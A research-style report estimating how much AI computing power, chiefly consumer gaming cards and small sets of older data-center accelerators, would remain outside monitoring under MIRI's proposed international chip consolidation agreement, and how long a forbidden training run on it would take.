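# How much AI computing power would remain outside a chip consolidation agreement, and what could be trained on it

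## What a consolidation agreement covers and how the remainder is estimated

A chip consolidation agreement is a proposed international agreement that would require owners of AI chips to keep any cluster above a set size in declared, monitored facilities. AI chips are the processors used to train and run AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors. Inspectors could then check that nobody was using the chips to train a forbidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is the main draft. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first released it in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

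Any workable consolidation agreement leaves some AI-capable hardware outside monitored facilities, because inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a gaming computer and will miss some of the chips they are supposed to find. The remainder is all of this unmonitored hardware. Part of it is the legal remainder, which owners may keep unmonitored because it falls below the size limit. The rest is hardware that the authorities overlooked, that somebody hid, or that is in a state that never joined.

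The danger depends on the absolute size of the remainder. Having 99 percent of the world's chips in monitored facilities would be reassuring only if the last one percent were too few to train something dangerous. Scher and colleagues give this reason for having authorities track down old chips as well as new ones in their draft agreement, even though new production will soon far exceed the existing stock.

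### Why computing power is the handle

Developers train a language model by having a computer repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and over the past decade more arithmetic has fairly dependably produced more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the amount of computation as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, and notes that the other ingredients (data, algorithms and finished models) are easy to copy and share. Chips, however, are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

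A regulator would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points out that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design.

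Governments have already set thresholds based on training compute, though with milder requirements. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a European Union threshold of 10^25 operations, now in force. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, which the government has since revoked. Neither rule attaches any duty to inference, the running of a finished model. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold.

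Limiting computation is an imperfect way to limit capability, as its advocates admit. Better data and algorithms yield a more capable model from the same computation. Erben and colleagues add that the link between capability and pre-training, the long first phase of training, has weakened as developers get more out of later training and out of letting models compute for longer before they answer. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware to try to keep the link between computation and capability steady. If some of that research continued despite the ban, a fixed limit on computation would permit increasingly capable models every year.

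### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

Two units with nearly the same name run through the whole subject. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic operations, and it measures how much work a training run takes. FLOP/s is the number of operations that hardware performs each second. One is like a distance and the other like a speed, and dividing the first by the second gives a time. (Some authors write FLOPS for the speed; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is one example.)

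Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 data-center chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or close to 10^15 FLOP/s. A 16-bit operation represents each number with 16 binary digits. According to MIRI, the H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

MIRI and the research group Epoch AI define the H100-equivalent differently. MIRI uses a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides each chip's 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Chips such as the H100 run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are coarser but often good enough. The two counts agree for chips that also double their speed at 8 bits, but a chip that gains nothing from 8-bit numbers comes out at half as many H100-equivalents on Epoch's count as on MIRI's. Epoch's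 measurements of chip stocks are therefore not always exactly comparable with MIRI's limits.

### What the MIRI draft limits

The draft would set up a coalition, led at first by the United States and China, with a technical body to keep the registers and send the inspectors. It would restrict both training runs and hardware.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the training limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run and get approval before it starts, use only techniques from an approved list, and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above the training limit, but may not put more than 10^23 FLOP into training one further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. No authority could take those back,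 but it could still hope to prevent large modifications.

| Rule | FLOP | Effect | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold | 10^22 | Report, approval and monitoring above this | about 7 days |
| Limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 | Ban above this | about 73 days |
| Training limit | 10^24 | Ban above this | about 730 days |

The training limit was already below the frontier when MIRI chose it. MIRI compares it with two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24, and prices a run at the limit at around a million dollars. It describes the figure as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence, given the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. (Whether a model at that scale would be dangerous is a separate question, for a later section.)

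The main hardware figure is the size limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger set of AI chips is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must register and keep in a declared facility. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. At MIRI's ratio of three to ten ordinary consumer machines per H100, the limit is equivalent to about 50 to 160 of those machines.

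The draft counts any chip that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI, and leaves a more precise definition to an unwritten annex. Consumer graphics cards therefore belong in the remainder, though almost every owner falls far below the size limit. Without the annex, it is also unclear how closely authorities would follow sales of new gaming cards. Under the draft, monitors would track each new chip that is clearly an AI chip from the factory to its declared facility.

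### Why sixteen

Much of the argument for this number comes from the last column of the table. On sixteen H100s, a developer could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the training limit. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks that somebody might detect it. Normal practice supports this, since Erben and colleagues put the training time of leading models at two to four months and report a general belief that it will never exceed a year. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would reach the training limit in 117 days, an ordinary training time, which is a good reason not to set the size limit much higher.

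These times rest on assumptions that the draft calls realistic but optimistic, meaning they favour whoever is training the model. The draft assumes that the run uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rated speed compared with 16-bit, and achieves 50 percent of that doubled speed. This is equivalent to running the table's sixteen H100s at their full 16-bit rating for two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and a more usual 40 percent of the rated speed, the run would take five years.

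The limit is also meant not to affect ordinary people. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and nobody would accidentally exceed the limit by keeping a few old game consoles.

The difficulty of finding small clusters keeps the number from being lower. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A big data center shows up in satellite images and draws as much electricity as a town, whereas sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard. The draft's timetable therefore leaves the smallest clusters until last. Even so, MIRI concedes that clusters of sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably.

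This concession greatly affects any estimate of the remainder, because the size at which authorities can reliably find a cluster is well above the limit at which registration becomes mandatory. Unregistered clusters between the two sizes would be illegal but fairly likely to go undetected. The draft allows the technical body to lower the limit later, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. That would shrink the legal remainder, but it would also give inspectors more small clusters to find, and any they missed would still add their full computing power to the remainder.

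The definition of a covered cluster has changed once since publication. On 9 April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit, so a set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the amount in sixteen H100s) now needs registration regardless of its speed.

### Legal to own, illegal to combine

Article V of the draft, on consolidation, lets people keep small sets of chips unmonitored as long as they don't gather or network them into something larger than the size limit, move them from site to site to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The definition of a cluster supports these conditions by covering chips in one place, chips that share a fast connection, and any chips that their owners have networked "to perform workloads together". For chips networked this way, the definition sets no minimum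 connection speed or maximum distance.

Suppose that a thousand people each own hardware worth one H100-equivalent. This is legal, and none of them needs to register. If they link their machines to train a single model, they create an unregistered cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than sixty times the size limit, so it breaks the agreement even if the model is small. If the training run also passes 10^24 FLOP, that is a second violation.

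The agreement allows people to own the hardware in the legal remainder, such as gaming cards, but not to combine it, so the world total should not be treated as a permitted training cluster. An estimate still has to include this hardware because it will exist in large numbers whatever the rules on combining it, and, as MIRI itself puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." The ban affects how much of the hardware would ever join one training run.

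Scher and colleagues did not expect this to be a large problem. They ask parties only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, partly because they doubt that many loose H100-class chips will be unaccounted for once authorities have catalogued all the larger clusters. Rough figures can test that claim.

### The estimate as one formula

How long would it take to train a given model on the remainder? A single line of arithmetic gives the answer:

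T = C / (R × p × u × e)

T is the training time in seconds. The other letters stand for the following.

- C is the number of FLOP that the model needs.
- R is the total rated speed of the remainder in FLOP/s, summed over the installed base (the hardware still in working order) of each kind of chip outside monitored facilities.
- p, the participation rate, is the share of that computing power that joins the one training run.
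- u, utilization, is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves in practice.
- e, distributed efficiency, is the useful training that scattered hardware gets done, as a share of what the same chips would do in one cluster.

Apart from p and e, the formula above is standard. Erben and colleagues calculate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the rated speed of each, the duration and the utilization. Solving for the duration gives the rest of the formula. An ordinary data center does not need p and e because all its chips take part in the run and are in one place.

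Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, provides a check on the formula. Meta used 16,384 H100s, with a combined rating of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, for a run of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilization in language model training usually falls between 20 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, the formula gives 68 days, which is within the normal range of two to four months. The same run would take 190 years on one cluster at the size limit, so a single small cluster could not practically train a model of that size. Concern about the remainder therefore depends on many such clusters, or a great many consumer machines, training one model together.

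The factors p and e describe that case, and together with u they can greatly reduce the usable computing power of a large stock of hardware. As a purely illustrative example, if one percent of the remainder joins the run, the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, and spreading the chips across sites wastes half of the result, then every million H100-equivalents in the remainder does the work of 2,000 running at full speed in one place.

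R uses 16-bit ratings, so to avoid double counting, the extra speed of a run in 8-bit arithmetic is included only in u, which is measured against the 16-bit rating. By this convention, the times in MIRI's draft correspond to a u of 1. The factors also differ by type of hardware. For example, a gaming card on a home connection and a rack of older data-center chips will have different values of p and e. It is therefore more accurate to calculate R × p × u × e for each type and add the results. Some hardware could not usefully contribute to a model near the current frontier, even if its owner were willing. The part that could is the frontier-relevant compute, and p cannot exceed its share of the remainder.

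The quality of the evidence varies a lot between the factors. Sales figures and surveys constrain R, and developers have measured u many times in real training runs. The evidence for e comes from experiments, most of them far smaller than the runs in question. The participation rate is the hardest of the five to estimate because it depends on what people would choose to do under a ban that no state has enacted. The errors multiply along with the factors. If each of the five were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the longest value of T would be about a thousand times the shortest.

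## Counting the computing power of consumer graphics cards

Gaming PCs account for a large part of the computing power that would legally remain outside the agreement. The component that matters for AI is the graphics card, a circuit board with its own processor and memory. Market analysts call the card an add-in board and its processor a discrete GPU. Most other PCs have only integrated graphics, a much weaker unit inside the main processor. Nobody keeps a register of graphics cards, so analysts estimate how many are in use from shipments, user numbers or consumer spending. The three methods give similar totals of about 10 million H100-equivalents, with a reasonable range of 5 million to 20 million.

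### What one card is worth

Nvidia's data sheets list several speeds for each card, and the company advertises the largest. For training, the RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, is equivalent to about a fifth of an H100, even though its advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second is more than three times the H100's 990 trillion.

The advertised number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Training normally uses dense arithmetic, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,676 trillion. That speed is for 4-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the card runs at a quarter of it, 419 trillion. The chip also adds up the results of its multiplications, and training usually keeps these running totals in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The H100 does this at full speed, but Nvidia's gaming cards do it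 at half speed, which leaves about 210 trillion.

| Card and launch year | Memory | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | H100-equivalents | Same, by the draft's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 (2016) | 6 GB | 4 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| RTX 3060 (2021) | 12 GB | 25 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 24 GB | 165 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5070 (2025) | 12 GB | 62 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 210 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

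The GTX 1060 has no fast 16-bit mode, so its row uses the ordinary 32-bit speed. For comparison, an H100 has 80 GB of memory.

An H100 therefore has the computing power of nearly five RTX 5090s, sixteen RTX 5070s or almost forty RTX 3060s. MIRI's ratio of three to ten consumer machines per H100 fits expensive cards but overstates the power of ordinary ones.

The last column is based on how MIRI's draft rates chips. Besides the 990 trillion operations, the draft gives the H100 a Total Processing Performance of 15,840. This measure, taken from United States export controls, is a chip's dense speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever supported precision gives the highest result. The formula doesn't account for the size of the running totals, so it uses a gaming card's faster mode and rates the card at about twice its value for training. An inspector applying the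 draft would count an RTX 4090 as a third of an H100, but a developer training on it would get about a sixth of an H100's performance.

New cards could also become more useful for training if developers learned to train large models reliably in 4-bit arithmetic. An RTX 5090 would then perform about 85 percent as many operations per second as an H100, which has no 4-bit mode and peaks at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. This gain would be counted in u, and only for the newest cards.

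### The average card

Few people own an RTX 5090, so the total depends on which cards people own. The best evidence is the monthly hardware survey by Steam (2025), Valve's online shop for PC games. In November 2025 the most common cards were the laptop RTX 4060 (4.2 percent of surveyed machines), the RTX 3060 (4.2 percent) and the desktop RTX 4060 (4.0 percent). The RTX 4090 and 5090 together were in 1.2 percent. Averaging the rated speeds of all the discrete cards named in the survey, weighted by how common each card is, gives about 0.037 H100-equivalents per card.

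Newer cards have since raised the average a little. In the September survey (Steam, 2026), the RTX 5070 ranked first with 5.9 percent, up from 3.6 percent in August. Sales can't explain such a jump in one month. The share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language also rose by 7.4 points, so the sample had changed. By November the RTX 5070 was back at 3.7 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. The August figures, recovered by subtracting September's changes, give an average of 0.043. Rounding this to 0.04 is good enough because the estimate has much larger errors elsewhere.

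The survey covers only Steam users who opt in. They are probably keener gamers than the average graphics card owner, which would make 0.04 slightly too high. On the other hand, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*, Valve now reports only the card with the most memory when a PC has several, so a hobbyist's machine with four cards counts as having one.

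Valve also admitted there that the survey had misread the memory of some cards, and its memory table still looks unreliable. The share of machines with 16 GB was 8.1 percent in November 2025. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reported a share of 25.9 percent the following July. In November 2026 the share fell by more than nine points from the month before, to 17.7 percent. TechPowerUp noticed that the table of card models showed no such movement, so counting by model name is safer. In November 2025, about one machine in fifty had a card that comes with 24 GB or more (mainly the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX).

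### Counting from shipments

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research publishes how many graphics cards manufacturers ship each quarter. Its latest release, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026), gives 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Shipments since the start of 2024 total about 115 million. Quarterly shipments were above 11 million in mid-2021, slumped in 2022 and 2023, and then rose from 8.1 million in late 2024 to 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. Shipments averaged about 40 million a year over the whole period.

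In a steady market, the number of cards in use equals yearly shipments multiplied by the average lifespan. If 40 million cards ship each year, 240 million are in use if they last six years on average, or 120 million if they last three.

Both lifespans come from *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), a calculation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' best guess is a bell curve with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of one and a half, based on anecdotes that cards last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. The three-year figure comes from a study of graphics chips in a supercomputer, which were used much more heavily than gaming cards are. AI Impacts calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

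The Steam survey suggests that a six-year lifespan is much closer to the truth than a three-year one. In September 2026, about 18 percent of the named Nvidia gaming cards in the survey were models launched more than six years earlier. The three-year curve would leave almost no cards of that age in use, while the six-year curve would leave roughly a tenth. Some of the old models stayed on sale for years after launch, which could account for the rest of the difference.

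Jon Peddie Research also forecasts the installed base, but its forecasts have changed a lot. In late 2024 it expected 119 million cards in 2028, as GFreeman reported in *JPR*. By mid-2026 it expected 193 million in 2030 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Both times, the firm assumed that shipments would shrink. Its later projections of the installed base and shipments imply that a card stays in use for a little under five years.

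The shipment data have other weaknesses. Manufacturers' shipments are not sales to customers, as PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) points out, so some of the cards may be in warehouses. The count also isn't limited to consumer machines, since these boards are used in workstations, servers and mining farms too, according to TechPowerUp. The releases also contain small errors. Peddie, in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, gives year-over-year growth as both 28.3 and 8.3 percent, and only the higher figure is consistent with the 9.2 million boards shipped a year earlier.

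A more serious gap is that the count leaves out gaming laptops, because add-in boards are for desktop computers. In the Steam survey for November 2025, cards labeled as laptop models were about a fifth as common as other discrete cards, and some older laptop chips carry no label, so this undercounts laptops. Laptops would therefore add at least 40 million to a desktop base of 200 million. Their share may also be growing. *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the market's strength in the second quarter of 2026 to notebook graphics.

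### Counting from Nvidia's users

Nvidia sells its gaming cards under the name GeForce. For several years it has reported more than 200 million GeForce gamers. In 2024 it also gave a narrower figure of more than 100 million RTX cards in use. RTX cards, launched since 2018, have special units for the matrix arithmetic used in AI and provide nearly all the relevant computing power.

The Steam survey lets us split the 200 million GeForce cards by model. In November 2025, four in five GeForce cards on Steam were RTX cards, with an average speed of 0.045 H100-equivalents. At that share, there are 160 million RTX cards, which together equal about 7 million H100s. The other 40 million GeForce cards are older and average less than 0.007 H100-equivalents each, so they add only about 250,000. Adding AMD's cards in proportion to their share on Steam brings the total to about 8 million H100-equivalents.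 With the faster mix of cards from August 2026, the total is nearly 10 million.

Nvidia has an interest in reporting large numbers, and it has not explained how it arrived at these round ones. The number of gamers may also differ from the number of cards, since several people may share a PC and one person may own two. But Nvidia says "more than", and the figures are old. Most of the 115 million boards shipped since the start of 2024 were RTX cards, so the 2024 figure of 100 million must have grown a great deal. That figure alone gives 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is a reasonable floor.

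### Counting from spending

AI Impacts worked from spending on GPUs instead of a count of cards. For each year since 2010, it multiplied consulting firms' estimates of the world GPU market in dollars by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year and by the share of that year's chips that should still work. The yearly figures added up to a best guess of 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s for early 2023, with a range from 1.40 × 10^21 to 7.71 × 10^21. The low end uses the three-year lifespan, and the high end assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, added less than one percent to the best guess.

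Dividing the best guess by the speed of an H100 gives 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 million. But AI Impacts measured 32-bit speed. An RTX card is twice as fast on dense 16-bit numbers, so its contribution should double, while an older card without matrix units gains little or nothing. The choice of speed for the H100 matters even more. An H100 does only 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, and dividing by that figure would give 59 million H100-equivalents. This larger number is easy to produce by accident, but it has no practical use because nobody would train a large model in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic today.

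The AI Impacts total also covers more than consumer cards. The market reports it uses seem to include data-center chips and integrated graphics, including Apple's. AI Impacts could not see how the consulting firms reached their numbers because the reports are behind paywalls. In December 2024, it added a note that the speeds are probably maximum speeds.

A narrower version of this calculation uses more recent data. The world market for graphics cards was worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Peddie 2025, *Global add-in board market*). At launch prices of $549 and $1,999, the RTX 5070 and RTX 5090 both provide roughly 10^11 dense 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar, so buyers acquired about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s that quarter, or 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Six years of sales at this rate would total 21 million H100-equivalents. The true figure must be lower, because older cards provided fewer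 FLOP/s per dollar and many buyers pay more than the launch price.

Price changes are the main weakness of estimating computing power from spending. When memory is scarce or cryptocurrency miners are buying, spending rises without a matching rise in computing power. Peddie reported that sales of high-end cards jumped in the second quarter of 2026 as prices went up, and suspected that people were buying before prices rose further. The estimate also depends on whose revenue is counted. Sales of graphics boards were running at about $35 billion a year in late 2025, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion* gives less than half of that for Nvidia, which has nearly the whole market, because Nvidia mostly sells chips to the firms that make and sell the boards. Future estimates will not have a separate figure for Nvidia's gaming revenue, because the company now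 reports it together with consoles, robots, cars and other products, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment* explains.

### Low, central and high figures

| | Cards in use | Average H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 million | 0.04 | 5 million |
| Central | 240 million | 0.04 | 10 million |
| High | 360 million | 0.055 | 20 million |

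The central row assumes 200 million desktop cards (40 million a year, each lasting five years) and 40 million laptops, for a total of 240 million. Adding AMD's share to Nvidia's 200 million GeForce gamers gives a similar figure, about 225 million.

The low row, 5 million H100-equivalents, assumes a three-year lifespan and excludes laptops. The age of the cards on Steam makes the resulting card count hard to believe, but Nvidia's 100 million RTX cards would provide about the same computing power, so the total is worth keeping as a cautious lower estimate.

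The high row uses Peddie's forecast in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, which puts 3 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds in use by 2029, with discrete ones in 12 percent of PCs. If that percentage applied to the whole stock, there would be 360 million discrete cards. The row's average speed of 0.055 is plausible only if most of the old cards are no longer in use, since current-generation desktop cards average about 0.065. The row's total matches the 21 million from the spending calculation.

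The central figure adds about 10^22 FLOP/s to R in the formula for training time. A single machine of that speed would reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two minutes. Gaming cards clearly have enough total rated speed for a forbidden training run, so whether one could happen depends almost entirely on p, u and e.

The best cards make up a small part of the total. If the Steam shares hold for the whole installed base, the world has about 3.6 million RTX 4090s and 5090s, or about 0.65 million H100-equivalents. This is probably an underestimate, since people who buy these cards for AI work rather than games may never install Steam.

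### Compared with the world's AI chips

A common rough estimate counts 100 million gaming cards at a tenth of an H100 each, for a total of 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's stock of dedicated AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so by this estimate gaming cards would have had almost two thirds as much computing power as all the dedicated AI chips.

Sourced inputs give the same total as the illustration, 10 million H100-equivalents, because two errors in the illustration cancel out. There are more than twice as many cards as in the illustration, and the average card is less than half as fast. The illustration's figure of a tenth of an H100 per card is close to the average RTX card's rating under the draft's formula (about 0.09). Using that formula with the better count of cards would give nearly 20 million, more than the stock of AI chips. For training,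 10 million is the better number, and the comparison with December 2025 still holds.

The 15.7 million figure is already out of date, however. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 32 million by September 2026, and gaming cards would have fallen to about a third of the AI chips' total. The gap in new hardware is wider still. The 11.2 million graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were worth perhaps 0.7 million H100-equivalents, whereas Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the same three months. But gaming cards' shrinking share does little to reduce the danger, which depends on the absolute amount of computing power left outside the agreement.

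### How many cards reach the size limit

Nearly all of these cards are in homes, each with far less computing power than the size limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A few owners keep many cards in one place, and whether the draft would cover them depends on which test an inspector applies. The table gives the smallest number of cards that would exceed the size limit, counted in two ways, and the smallest number that would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB.

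| Card | By speed in training | By the draft's formula | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 622 | 311 | 107 |
| RTX 5070 | 257 | 129 | 107 |
| RTX 4090 | 96 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 76 | 38 | 41 |

For the two most expensive cards, the rating formula and the memory limit set similar thresholds of around 40 to 50 cards. For ordinary cards, the memory limit is much stricter. A gaming café with 100 PCs, each with an RTX 5070, would be just within the limit. One with 150 would have to register, even though its customers only play games and its cards are equivalent to only about nine H100s for training.

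Cryptocurrency mining farms would exceed the limits more easily. A farm with 1,000 RTX 3060s has 26 H100-equivalents by speed in training and more than nine times the memory that would require registration. Even twelve RTX 4090s in a hobbyist's garage come to only two H100-equivalents in training, or four by the draft's formula, and have less than a quarter of that memory.

If the annex on hardware, which has not been written, includes gaming cards, cafés and farms with a hundred or more cards would no longer count toward the computing power legally left outside the agreement. The central estimate doesn't subtract their cards from the 240 million, because nobody publishes a count of large cafés or surviving farms. The resulting error is surely small compared with the uncertainty about how long a card lasts.

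### Consoles, Apple computers and phones

Games consoles would add the most hardware that looks usable for AI, but owners can't easily use it that way because a console normally runs only software that its maker has approved. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles, each rated at about 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.02 H100-equivalents. Together they come to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Xbox consoles would add some more.

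Apple's recent computers have their graphics processor on the main chip. An ordinary model performs about 4 trillion operations per second, so 100 million of them would add only 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Their memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share, is unusual. Apple has sold a desktop model with 512 GB. Three of these would exceed the draft's memory limit if shared memory counts, though together they would have less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

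Four billion phones, each performing roughly one trillion operations per second, would total 4 million H100-equivalents. But a phone has only a few gigabytes of memory to spare, and under a heavy load it slows down within minutes to avoid overheating. The central figure of 10 million therefore excludes phones, along with the consoles and Apple's computers.

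## Older data-center accelerators and clusters below the size limit

Most of the world's dedicated AI chips, also called accelerators, are in large data centers that a consolidation agreement would cover. Universities, small companies and hobbyists own some of the rest in sets small enough to stay unmonitored. These sets add roughly 1 million H100-equivalents to the computing power that could legally remain outside the agreement, a tenth of what gaming cards add, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 million to 3 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from cluster sizes, because chip sales are fairly well documented but nobody publishes a count of small clusters.

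### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales, last updated on 24 November 2026, implies that chip companies had sold about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

That total combines Epoch AI's sales figures with projections from growth rates. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI had listed by late January 2026 add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 12.6 million in mid-2025 and 16.5 million at the end of September 2025. Epoch AI says the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 21 million at the end of the year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. Applying that rate from mid-2025 gives 33 million for mid-2026, so sales in the first half of 2026 were about 12 million. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*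 that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the third quarter of 2026 added about 8 million more.

Epoch AI's earlier figure of 15.7 million for December 2025 was therefore too low, and so are projections from it, such as 32 million for September 2026. With a total of 40 million, gaming cards together have about a quarter as much computing power as the dedicated chips.

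One other published figure implies a slightly higher world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the more than 60 very large sites on Epoch AI's list totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the AI computing power in use. But the list includes sites still under construction, so the 12 million and the 27 percent may not cover exactly the same computing power.

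### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware between chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, this revenue was $11.3 billion, mostly from the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. At $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, $11.3 billion would have bought between 750,000 and 1.1 million A100s. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is near the bottom of that range, partly because some of the revenue came from the first H100s.

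Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's method. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper chips, which would correspond to 5 million chips at the average price of $25,000 implied by Huang's figures. Epoch AI uses a price closer to $30,000.

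Epoch AI's methods for other companies are rougher. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and the chips' price from production costs. For Amazon, it uses one company disclosure, some evidence from large data centers and a few analysts' estimates, and for Huawei it relies on analysts' counts.

Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges for many of its estimates, and most run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Random errors in single quarters partly cancel in the total, but a wrong price would affect every quarter in which Epoch AI used it. A range of 30 to 50 million for September 2026 seems reasonable.

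The database also covers only recent years, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, around the end of 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the others. It leaves out gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars and the L40, a cheaper Nvidia data-center chip from 2023. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been thrown away. None of this changes the world total much, because recent sales are so large. It matters more for the legal remainder, since small owners are most likely to have old and cheap chips.

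### How much of the stock is old

The table groups the sales listed by Epoch AI up to the end of September 2025.

| Chips | Millions sold | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 (since 2022) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 5.9 | 4.6 | 28% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.3 | 5.7 | 35% |
| Google TPU | 5.4 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.9 | 1.5 | 9% |
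| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3% |

The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The Hopper row also includes two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. The H20 is so slow that the 1.5 million sold come to only 0.2 million H100-equivalents.

Chips older than the H100 are now a small part of the total. The A100s and A800s sold since 2022 account for 2 percent, and older models from Google, Amazon and AMD would add about three quarters as much as that. Epoch AI's 8-bit measure probably undercounts old designs slightly. For example, Google's TPU v4 is worth 0.14 of an H100 by that measure and 0.28 by the 16-bit measure in MIRI's draft.

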